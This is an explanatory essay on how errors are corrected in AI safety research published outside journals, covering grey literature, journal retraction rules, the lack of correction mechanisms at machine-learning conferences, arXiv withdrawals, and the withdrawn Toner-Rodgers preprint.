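# Corrections, retractions and incentives in AI safety reports published outside journals

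## Grey literature and why AI safety relies on it

AI safety is research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Its researchers work at universities, AI companies, non-profit institutes, think tanks and government bodies, and much of what they find never appears in an academic journal. They publish it instead in reports on institute websites, documents that companies release with new models, or posts on web forums. Librarians call this grey literature, meaning research and analysis that organisations or individuals issue outside journals and commercial academic publishing.

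The difference between journal articles and grey literature matters most when a claim turns out to be wrong. A journal editor normally asks independent experts to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it, a process called peer review. The journal can later correct or retract the article even if its authors object. Grey literature has no such editor, so the organisation that made a claim usually decides for itself how hard to check it and whether to admit a mistake.

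### What counts as grey

The most common definition of grey literature comes from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg. It covers material "produced on all levels of government, academics, business and industry", in print or electronic form, but "not controlled by commercial publishers". A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing "is not the primary activity of the producing body". In *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, Schöpfel (2011) surveyed about a hundred people, most of them information specialists, on this definition. More than 60% still found it useful, but only 11% thought it needed no revision. Schöpfel himself objected that it covers almost everything on the web. His proposed "Prague definition" keeps the older text and adds that the document must be protected by intellectual property rights and be good enough for a library or repository to want to collect and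 keep it. Control of publication is still what distinguishes grey literature from white (commercially published) literature, since the quality test only excludes material not worth keeping.

A lot of AI safety writing is grey literature. Think tanks and consultancies write reports. AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards behind a new model, and threat reports, which describe how people have misused the company's products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Evaluators, who test models that others have built, post notes on their results on their own sites. University researchers circulate working papers. A good deal of research on alignment (getting AI systems to act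 as people intend) appears as posts on LessWrong, a forum rooted in the rationalist movement, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

The table sets out who publishes each kind and who could order a correction, meaning a public notice that fixes a stated error.

| Document | Who publishes it | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Think-tank report | A policy institute such as RAND or the Centre for the Governance of AI | The institute's management |
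| Consultancy report | A consulting firm, for a client or to advertise its expertise | The firm; a client can press for one under its contract |
| Company system card or threat report | An AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI | The company; a regulator or court only where the text breaks a law |
| Evaluator's note | A testing body such as the non-profit METR or the UK AI Security Institute | The evaluator, or the ministry above it if it is a state body |
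| University working paper | The authors or their research centre | The authors; the university, if it finds misconduct |
| Forum post | The author, on a site such as LessWrong | The author; moderators can remove the post |

The New York wording could exclude think tanks, because publishing reports is arguably their main activity. The sensible reading still includes them, since they are not in the publishing business. Forum posts meet the older definitions but may fail the Prague one, since few libraries collect them, and Schöpfel wondered whether blogs and tweets were literature at all. Still, a long post with a named author, a method and results differs from a working paper mainly in where it appears. It makes sense to count such posts as grey literature and to leave out passing comments.

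Preprints further blur the line between grey literature and formal publication. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, or without it, usually on a server such as arXiv. Many computer scientists then submit the same paper to a conference, which in their field fills much of the role that journals have elsewhere. For example, the arXiv copy of De et al. (2026), an analysis of how companies talk about AI safety, is dated 26 January 2026 but also carries the details of CHI, a peer-reviewed conference on human-computer interaction that met in April. The conference had evidently accepted the paper already, so a reader who assumed it was unreviewed because it was on arXiv would have been mistaken.

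Schöpfel answers such cases by saying that the same type of document can be grey or white at different times. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied the evidence in public comments to US agencies and needed a rule that could be applied thousands of times. It classed each paper by its status on the day the commenter submitted it. That rule seems right for thinking about errors too, because the checks that matter are the ones a claim had passed when someone relied on it.

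A think-tank report is still grey literature even if outside experts reviewed it. Schöpfel quotes another writer who calls it a "misconception" that grey literature is not peer reviewed, since many reports go through several levels of internal and agency review. Schöpfel's own surveys in France and Belgium found some kind of quality control on up to 60% of items. Such review can make a report much more trustworthy, but the think tank decides what to do with the reviewers' comments and controls the text afterwards, so nobody outside the think tank gains the power to correct the report.

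### How much of the field lies outside peer review

There is no good figure for AI safety as a whole, partly because the databases that could be used for counting leave out the relevant documents. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it. They had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, and they left out system cards.

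In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed AI safety research. They searched the academic indexes Web of Science and Scopus up to 1 November 2023 and added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. The search did not cover most preprints or anything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use their survey to argue that AI safety is much broader than worry about human extinction. The papers they found do deal largely with practical problems, and the largest group deals with noisy or unusual data. But the survey left out forums that, as they acknowledge, are central places for discussing AI safety in certain communities, and those communities are the most occupied with extinction and loss of control. A search of journal indexes would make their work look rare even if it were common.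 The survey is therefore good evidence that a large body of practical, peer-reviewed safety research exists, but poor evidence of what share of the field that research makes up.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later filled part of this gap in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, bringing the collection to 1,780. The added papers make up nearly four-fifths of the collection, but this does not mean that the same share of the field escapes peer review, because some of them may well have gone through conferences and the new search ran until July 2025. The study again left out blog posts, this time because they seldom have usable metadata.

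Of the 50 papers in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and their security, 37 were preprints, 3 were released by laboratories and only 10 had appeared at peer-reviewed venues. Most of the 50 were recent, so some of the preprints were probably still awaiting a decision. Tran and colleagues traced 921 distinct preprints cited in comments to US agencies and found that 401 (43.5%) later passed peer review. They suspect that this share will rise as newer preprints complete the process.

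Other kinds of checking may be even rarer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. This was a very small pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from zero to 27.8%. Even at the top of that range, independent verification would be uncommon.

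### Why researchers publish this way

The most obvious reason AI safety relies on grey literature is speed. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) reports that peer review delays publication by six months to two years. Conferences are quicker, but Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center also told the magazine that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing.

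Confidential data is another obstacle. Companies hold the user conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test results, and Strauss and colleagues argue that this makes safety claims nearly impossible to verify independently. A journal could publish a paper based on such data, but its reviewers could do little more than trust the company's account. A company that publishes on its own site avoids this problem, and its lawyers and communications staff can clear the text first. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that this clearance process was an "enormous apparatus" and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances.

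There are also few suitable venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. The general machine-learning conferences take safety papers, but reviewing for them is hard and unpaid, and enough reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, one of the largest, publicly condemned the practice. Other reasons are less respectable. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, they tended to say that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that everyone was too busy. These answers sound more like the habits of a group content with its own company than complaints about journals.

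### The field as a community

Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her co-authors studied those habits in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that three overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The three are effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to human survival. They trace this community through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions.

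Ahmed and her co-authors mainly argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings on safety papers that other members have posted. Money helps this process. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily. She said some computer science professors accepted his foundation's money as they would any other grant.

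If this is right, the people best placed to catch a mistake in a forum post often share its author's assumptions, and sometimes the author's funder. That is a reason to worry about how well posts are checked, but it would take a different kind of study to show that the community's research contains more mistakes than other research. Transformer's article also raises the concern about groupthink, but says the forums offer detailed, quick and good-faith discussion that traditional venues rarely do.

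The contrast with journals is complicated by the study itself, a critique of an inward-looking community that was reviewed by fellow contributors to the same special issue. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. The study is still white literature by the definitions above.

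The community seems to have said little in reply. When a reader posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few comments were about the density of the text, not the argument. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, discussed the study approvingly and added that different groups use the term "AI safety" without agreeing on what it means. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 survey of 383 papers comes closest to a counterargument, since it suggests that the community Ahmed describes is only one part of the field. But the two studies cover largely different material, because the survey left out the forums that Ahmed examined.

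### Policy readers

The remaining reason for publishing outside journals is the audience. Think tanks write largely for officials, who want an answer while a decision is still open and may have no journal subscription. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), a study of a large database of policy documents, found that 31.0% of think-tank documents cited at least one scholarly work, while 38.0% cited other policy documents. An error can therefore spread from one report to another without a referee checking any of them.

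Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research. Businesses cited only about 17 research articles for every 100 websites. These figures don't show how much the agencies relied on the material they received. But Suh and colleagues point out that the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many organisations use as a guide, itself cites preprints.

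Errors matter because policymakers act on these reports, often within months. US agencies commonly give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a mistaken claim can enter the official record well before a journal's reviewers would have finished checking it.

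## How journals correct and retract

Journals usually publish claims later than think tanks do, but they have written rules for handling claims that turn out to be wrong. Many editors take their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers. The third version of COPE's *Retraction guidelines*, published on 4 September 2025, describes retraction as a way to alert readers to articles so badly flawed that nobody can rely on their findings. The flaw may come from fraud or an honest mistake, and COPE stresses that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors.

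### The four notices

The table below lists what an editor can do about a credible complaint. The first three tests come from a workflow in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, which draws on COPE's guidance but has no official standing. The fourth comes from *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), recommendations from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body.

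| Notice | When an editor uses it | What happens to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions standing, and there is no misconduct | It remains a sound part of the literature |
| Expression of concern | The doubts are serious and credible, but the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation is still going on | It keeps its title and gains a link to the warning |
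| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or clear evidence of misconduct | Readers can still open it, but it carries a "RETRACTED" label |
| Retraction with replacement | The journal retracts the article but is willing to publish a substantially changed version | The original carries the label, and the new version gets its own identifier or version number |

An honest mistake, such as a wrong figure in a table, calls for a correction if the main result still holds and a retraction if it doesn't. An editor can also retract an article for misconduct, such as plagiarism or hiding a major conflict of interest, even if the findings might be right. Editors can retract a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, if its conclusions depend on work that other journals have since retracted.

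The line between correction and retraction is less clear in practice. Cohen (2025), in *Corrections and Retractions NAS remarks*, listed how sociology journals had handled coding errors (mistakes in preparing or analysing data). The American Sociological Review printed corrections to two papers whose authors had found the errors themselves, although the results changed and only some of the hypotheses were still supported. The Journal of Health and Social Behavior retracted a paper after other people found a coding error in it, and published a corrected paper under the same title.

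The journal's editor makes the final decision, unless the editor has a conflict of interest or is otherwise compromised. The publisher may help to investigate and may recommend an outcome, but COPE wants to keep business interests out of the decision. Authors cannot veto it, whereas a think tank decides whether to correct or retract its own reports.

NISO says journals should remove an article only as a last resort, in cases such as a court order, a breach of privacy or a danger to public health. Even then, the title and the authors' names should stay online. NISO also advises against "partial retractions". COPE rejects them because readers cannot tell which parts of the article they can still trust.

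### From complaint to marked article

A retraction usually begins when a reader, or one of the volunteer "sleuths" who look for bad papers, writes to the journal. The editor asks the authors for an explanation and often for their data, and may ask their university to investigate. Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, editors should not delay a retraction because the authors are uncooperative or the university has not finished investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. If the case will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. That notice can be followed by a correction, a retraction or a finding that nothing was wrong, or it can stay up permanently if the doubts can't be resolved.

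An editor who decides to retract an article then writes a notice. The notice should give the reason, mention any outside investigation that bears on the case, and be free to read even if the article is not. It can name the person who spotted the problem if that person agrees. The journal should make a reasonable effort to show the authors the notice before publishing it, and they can state whether they agree with it.

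Under NISO's guidance, the retraction notice is a separate publication, and the notice and the article link to each other. The publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of the article's title, watermarks the PDF and adds the date of retraction to the first page. The colon distinguishes the label from a title that happens to begin with the word "Retracted". One of NISO's examples is a 2021 article in the Arabian Journal of Geosciences that combined rainfall in mountainous regions with the fatigue of athletes, which the journal retracted about six months after publication.

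The publisher must also update the metadata, the machine-readable record that library catalogues and search services use to find an article. It sends the new record to the services that received the old one, and considers telling the authors' employers and funders, and any preprint server that hosts an earlier version. NISO lists 20 pieces of information for a notice's record, of which only eight are essential. The reason for the retraction is only "recommended", so a record can include every essential item without showing whether the retraction was for misconduct or an honest mistake.

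These practices are all voluntary, and they help much less with corrections and expressions of concern than with retractions. NISO left corrections out of its scope, and publishers generally don't watermark an article that is under an expression of concern. A reader who opens a saved PDF could therefore easily miss either kind of notice.

### How often and how fast

Oransky (2025), in *Retractions*, counts about 40 retractions in 2000 and more than 10,000 in 2023. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a news site that keeps the main database of retractions. Much of the peak around 2023 came from one publisher, Wiley, which retracted 11,000 papers after buying a smaller company, Hindawi, according to Retraction Watch's testimony at a US congressional hearing in April 2026. RetractBASE, an open database, recorded 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024, though late entries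 may reduce that drop.

Retraction counts rise partly because scientists publish more papers. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, therefore calculated the share of each year's papers that journals later retracted. Their data covered over 107 million works from 1992 to 2021, of which about 31,000, or roughly 3 in 10,000, had been retracted. The rate doubled every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 6.0), or grew about 13% a year, and was 0.12% for papers published in 2021. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites an annual rate above 0.2% for 2022.

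It is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from worse research and how much from closer inspection. Oransky leans towards inspection. In *Rising Retraction Rates*, he told Bradford that the growth resembles the effect of cancer screening, since a disease looks rare until doctors start testing for it. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) goes further, arguing that retraction rates reveal almost nothing about the literature because 40% to over 80% of unretracted papers may be unreliable. That range is wide enough to invite doubt, but the basic point doesn't depend on it. Cohen found no retractions between 2020 and 2025 in 12 sociology journals, and it would be remarkable if none of them had published a serious error in that time.

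Most retractions are for misconduct, which accounted for 60% of the total as of April 2026, according to Bradford. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the blog of the publisher MDPI, sorted the retractions of 2025 by the most serious problem in each. Compromised peer review and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers, together made up 43%, manipulated citations 23%, and manipulated images or data 15%. MDPI has an interest in how people see retractions, and its staff had to judge which problem was worst in each case. Still, both sources suggest that a rising retraction rate is poor evidence that journals are getting better at fixing honest mistakes.

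Venturini and colleagues found a median delay of about two years between publication and retraction over the last decade of their data. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文乐乐, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the typical delay in Retraction Watch's database at about 2.4 years. Both figures are measured from publication. Nobody knows how long journals take to act on a complaint, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of the problem.

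### Where journals fall short

COPE tells editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as they are convinced that an article is unreliable, but gives no deadline. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose investigations have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague. He thinks the notice should follow the decision within a few weeks, whereas it can now take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies widely. That is a fair defence of slow inquiries, but Grey was complaining about the delay between the decision and the notice.

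Notices are often vague too. Chescheir complained that some contain nothing beyond the fact that the paper has been retracted. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* acknowledges that publishers may avoid plain language for fear of being sued. A journal may also need a university's consent before it can make a finding of misconduct public, according to NISO.

Editors sometimes decline to publish a correction even when they agree that an article is wrong. Cohen submitted two corrections to the American Sociological Review. By his account, the editors conceded the error both times but declined to publish the corrections because they would waste page space and create controversy. He also objects to the "comment and reply" format, in which a journal prints a critic's argument next to the author's answer and leaves the article unchanged. The American Sociological Association's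 2018 guide for its editors does not contain the word "retraction".

Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies publishing, told Bradford that scientists move on from bad studies. He would have editors attach a note of concern to fraudulent papers instead of retracting them. Specialists may move on, because colleagues tell them which results to ignore, but an official who finds the paper through a search engine has no such colleagues. Hanson accepts that newcomers to a field benefit from a warning.

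### Why authors resist

Authors have good reasons to fear a retraction, even if they did nothing dishonest. When most retractions are for misconduct, a colleague who sees one with no explanation can reasonably suspect fraud. The vaguer the notice, the more an honest author's reputation suffers for other people's misconduct. The same vagueness helps dishonest authors, because it leaves open the possibility of an innocent mistake. A retraction also takes away one of the author's publications, in a profession that hires and promotes people largely by how many they have.

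Dorothy Bishop, a British investigator of research integrity, argues that authors should stop linking retraction with misconduct, and the editor of Science made a similar argument in 2022. Such appeals seem unlikely to achieve much while the statistics justify the suspicion. It would help more for notices to say plainly when authors found and reported their own mistake, which removes most of the doubt. Retraction with replacement also lets those authors keep a valid paper. When a journal retracts hundreds of papers at once, some authors may have had no part in the fraud. COPE now advises editors to offer them a fresh review before the notices appear, according to Retraction Watch.

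### The National Academies study

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, published a report on these problems, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, on 24 November 2026. A committee of 14 led by the cell biologist Randy Schekman wrote it. Schekman said that one aim was to lower the "huge psychological barrier" to correcting honest mistakes. The project's web page, *Corrections and Retractions*, lists the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and two private funders as sponsors.

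Its main proposal, 文乐乐 reports, is that editors should finish most inquiries into a single article within 12 weeks, and nearly all within six months. Even 12 weeks is longer than US agencies usually allow for public comments on a proposed rule. Journals should also disclose when they learned of a problem. They should look for errors themselves, which COPE does not ask of them, for example by auditing a whole journal or watching the websites where readers post criticisms. C. K. Gunsalus, a specialist in research ethics at the University of Illinois, called these ideas sensible and useful, but warned that other parts of the report restate norms that everyone endorses but few can enforce.

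The Academies had planned to release the report on 19 November but delayed it after the journal Science found references that looked fabricated, according to בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report. National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) gives a milder account, saying that some citations had the authors' first names wrong but referred to real and relevant publications. Staff then checked every citation and ran an AI-detection tool over the text, which flagged nothing. The report is itself grey literature, and its correction went roughly as a correction should. Outsiders noticed a problem, and within five days the publisher had checked the document and publicly explained what was wrong. But the Academies' own policy already required staff to verify every citation, and an earlier round of checking had missed these errors.

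### The gap at machine-learning conferences

The conferences that publish much of the peer-reviewed research on AI lack most of these procedures for correcting and retracting papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the largest ones, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance. They generally have no way to attach a correction either. Authors can withdraw their own papers, but hardly any do, even after admitting a mistake. ICLR allows public comments on the website OpenReview, but few people read them and no independent expert checks them.

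Venturini and colleagues found that computer science has about 4.5 times the overall retraction rate, but a field can have a high rate and still leave errors at its leading conferences uncorrected. They warn that databases cover conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate the figure. Mass retractions of fake papers from minor journals probably explain much of the rest. RetractBASE lists over a thousand retracted articles from each of two journals, Hindawi's Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience and the Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems.

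Schaeffer and colleagues give several examples of such errors. One paper, which won an award at ICML in 2022, claimed that a way of compressing training data also protected privacy. Critics replied that the method did no better than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was meant to prove. In an example closer to AI safety, a 2020 OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback gave a formula for how far the distribution of a model's answers shifts when a system generates several and keeps the best. Later researchers showed that the formula gives only an upper bound, and a loose one. By then other studies had used it to measure what happens when a model is optimized too heavily for an imperfect judge's scores. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether those results change.

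Critics have little reason to write up what they find. One researcher discovered that a new training method looked good only because its authors had badly tuned the method they compared it with. He posted this on Twitter but never published a paper on it because he thought the field would not value one. Published critiques may also get little attention. One in the online journal Distill has 2% of the citations of the paper it criticised.

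Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge each submission on its rigour, whether it attacks a central claim, how influential the criticised work is and whether the criticism is constructive. The original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. The proposal is modelled on the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which NeurIPS created because its ordinary reviewers undervalued that kind of work.

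Schaeffer and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal for a special track. One is that the main conference tracks already accept some refutations, including one that won an award. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work and occasionally connected with its authors. Another objection is that a special track might attract petty or hostile submissions, or refutations that are wrong themselves. The claims in one critique of a defence against adversarial attacks had to be revised after its authors found errors in their own experiments. Strict review would reduce these risks, but the same conferences already struggle to find enough qualified reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote several of the refutations they cite, and they admit to relying partly on anecdotes.

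The track would make criticism more visible and more respectable, which seems worthwhile. But it would work much like the comment and reply that Cohen complains about in sociology. Readers would find a reviewed critique next to the flawed paper and have to decide for themselves who was right, because the conference would still have nobody who could retract the paper.

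## How preprints are revised and withdrawn

Many of the papers that machine-learning conferences cannot correct are also on the preprint server arXiv, where authors can correct them at any time. arXiv's moderators screen submissions, but under its rules, authors make most decisions about errors in their papers.

### New versions

arXiv treats every paper it has made public as a permanent part of the scientific record. An author who wants to change one can replace it or withdraw it, and either step creates a new numbered version, according to *Submission Version Availability*, one of arXiv's help pages. The paper's web address then opens the newest version by default. A submission history on the same page lists the older ones, which anyone can still download.

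A replacement may correct a single equation or change the whole paper. arXiv sometimes asks people who keep attempting a famous proof to post each attempt as a new version of the same paper, so two versions can have little in common except their identifier. It therefore helps to include the version number when citing a preprint for a particular result.

Authors cannot change the text of a public arXiv paper without creating a new version. arXiv's help page *To replace an article* explains that changes made without one would in effect carry the date of the previous version, which would invite abuse. The rule prevents the silent edits that anyone who controls a website can make. arXiv also asks authors to describe what they changed, and warns that readers will otherwise "generally assume the worst". An author could still describe a serious correction as minor, but readers can compare the two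 versions. After the fifth version, arXiv stops listing a paper's revisions in its daily emails.

### Withdrawal and removal

When an author withdraws a paper, arXiv adds a version with no text to download. That version's page gives the reason and the name of whoever withdrew the paper. The earlier versions stay available, with a banner on their web pages about the withdrawal. *Withdrawing an article* tells authors to give a specific reason, written for arXiv's readers. arXiv does not let authors withdraw a paper because a journal has published it or because they are updating it. A withdrawal does not always mean that something was wrong, since authors who merge two papers can withdraw one and point readers to the other.

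Authors can delete a submission from the server before arXiv announces it, but after that a paper "cannot be completely removed".

Other servers use the word "withdrawal" differently. The Open Science Framework, which hosts preprints, removes a withdrawn paper's content but leaves basic details such as the title and authors. Its help page, *Withdrawing a Preprint*, says that giving a reason is optional. According to *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the biology server bioRxiv keeps the text but stamps "Withdrawn" on the PDFs of all earlier versions, and since August 2023 it has also put the word before the title in the metadata. This is close to what NISO recommends for retracted journal articles. arXiv's instructions mention the banner but no mark on the PDF, so someone who gets the file from a colleague could easily miss the withdrawal.

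arXiv's instructions for withdrawing a paper are addressed to its authors, who fill in a form from their own accounts. Administrators have sometimes acted themselves. An old email in a University of Southampton archive, *Re: Copyright*, reproduces a series of withdrawal notices, including one for a book summary "withdrawn by arXiv administrators". But the help pages on versions and withdrawals don't set out when administrators will do this. bioRxiv is clearer. It may withdraw a paper if the author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour, but it sends readers with suspicions to the institution because it lacks the resources to investigate.

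### Why authors withdraw papers

Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected arXiv's withdrawal notices in WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn papers that runs from the server's launch to September 2024. They used the authors' comments to draw up ten categories of reason, ranging from critical errors to policy violations. They then tested an automatic method that sorts the comments without needing worked examples. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score reflects how well the method identifies the reason an author gave, not whether that reason was true.

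The largest category of withdrawals covers factual, methodological and other critical errors, such as flawed experiments and broken proofs. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which used the dataset to build a collection of papers with known errors, reports 6,018 papers in this category, or about 43% of the total. In journals, most retractions are for misconduct. The difference probably has more to do with who writes the notices than with the honesty of preprint authors, since people who withdraw their own papers may admit to a broken proof but would rarely admit to inventing data.

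Many of the notices are too vague to be much use. One gives no reason beyond "some mistakes". Several authors gave the same explanation, "a crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently because arXiv once supplied the sentence as a template. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* excluded these cases, duplicates, papers not in English, and errors that a reader could not have found from the manuscript alone, such as bugs in code or unreliable raw data. That left 1,225 papers, about a fifth of the category.

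Withdrawal is also rare. The research institute Data & Society reports that arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. That is far more than the total number of withdrawn papers in the WithdrarXiv dataset. The dataset misses many corrections, however, because an author who can fix a mistake will normally post a replacement instead of withdrawing the paper.

### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

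arXiv's system works best when authors want to correct their mistakes. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested what happens when the author does not cooperate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment in which a large US company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings. The paper also reported that the best researchers nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. It was an economics paper, not AI safety research, but people drew on it in debates about how much AI would speed up science.

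Toner-Rodgers's paper was well known before it reached arXiv. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, traced its rise. Toner-Rodgers first presented the work at an MIT lunch seminar in June 2024. In November he presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, and it was cited in testimony to Congress. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) shared the abstract that month. The arXiv version is dated 24 December. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings. According to Futurism, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, one of two prominent MIT economists who championed the paper, called it "fantastic".

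Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the technology sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. The only US materials companies he knew of with that many scientists were 3M and Corning, and he could not see why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025, 12 days after the paper appeared on arXiv, he emailed his doubts to the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Five days later, *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), an article on an MIT website, still said that both men had "raved" about the research.

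The two professors looked into Elkan's questions and took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February. Corning had meanwhile complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web domain corningresearch.com, whose owner could have sent emails that seemed to come from the company. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won control of the domain.

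The paper kept gaining readers during MIT's inquiry, which was confidential. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a Materials Research Society workshop on 5 March. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for the US Congress, and the European Central Bank both cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. The research service's document on how generative AI is changing work is dated 27 March, and the bank's document on the transformative power of AI is dated 1 April. Elkan had raised his doubts nearly three months earlier, but the arXiv page did not mention them.

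MIT first commented publicly on 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). It declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", but cited student privacy laws for not disclosing what the inquiry had found. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. When he did not, MIT wrote to arXiv itself, arguing that the paper might violate the server's code of conduct and asking it to mark the paper as withdrawn. Futurism wrongly reported this as a request to remove the paper, which arXiv's rules don't allow.

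arXiv probably marked the paper as withdrawn before the end of May. The entry for Toner-Rodgers's paper in IDEAS, an index of economics research, records a revision that month. Under arXiv's rules this means either a replacement or a withdrawal, and it is hard to believe that he chose that moment to post an improved version. The entry does not show whether he finally made the request or administrators acted without him. It also carries no warning. A second index, EconPapers, still displayed Toner-Rodgers's abstract on 25 December 2025, including the 44% figure, with no mention of a withdrawal.

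Toner-Rodgers gave other students a different explanation. He said the data were real, but that after the company wanted to pull out, he had faked the agreement allowing him to use them. Corning and 3M told the Wall Street Journal that they had not run the experiment or given him data. Dugan and Lahart concluded that he appeared to have invented the entire study.

They also obtained two earlier drafts. In the April 2024 draft, the scientists worked in 421 teams, and AI produced more than three-quarters of the ideas. In the September draft, there were 221 teams, and AI produced 57% of the ideas. Toner-Rodgers had posted only the later text on arXiv. If he had posted both drafts, any reader could have found these changes in the version history.

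### Do preprints correct faster?

Supporters of preprints can argue that open papers are corrected faster than journal articles because they have more readers to notice mistakes, critics can respond in public without waiting for an editor, and authors can easily post a new version. The Toner-Rodgers case gives some support to the point about readers, less to the point about critics, and shows the limits of posting new versions.

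His paper was widely read, and its fame may have helped it reach Elkan. But many economists and journalists had already read or heard about it without publicly raising concerns. Elkan's experience mattered more than the size of the audience. He had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and knew something about the companies that employ materials scientists. An obscure preprint may never find such a reader, and the growing number of submissions makes finding one less likely. Data & Society reports that much of the recent increase comes from new authors who used language models to produce something that looks like a research paper.

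At first, Elkan wrote privately to two professors, much as a journal reader would write to the editor, and MIT investigated in private. The privacy was reasonable because he had grounds for suspicion but no proof, and a false accusation could have ruined a student's career. A journal could have published an expression of concern during the inquiry, but arXiv's help pages describe no equivalent. A critic can post a comment on arXiv, but only as a separate paper with its own identifier, not as a new version of the original.

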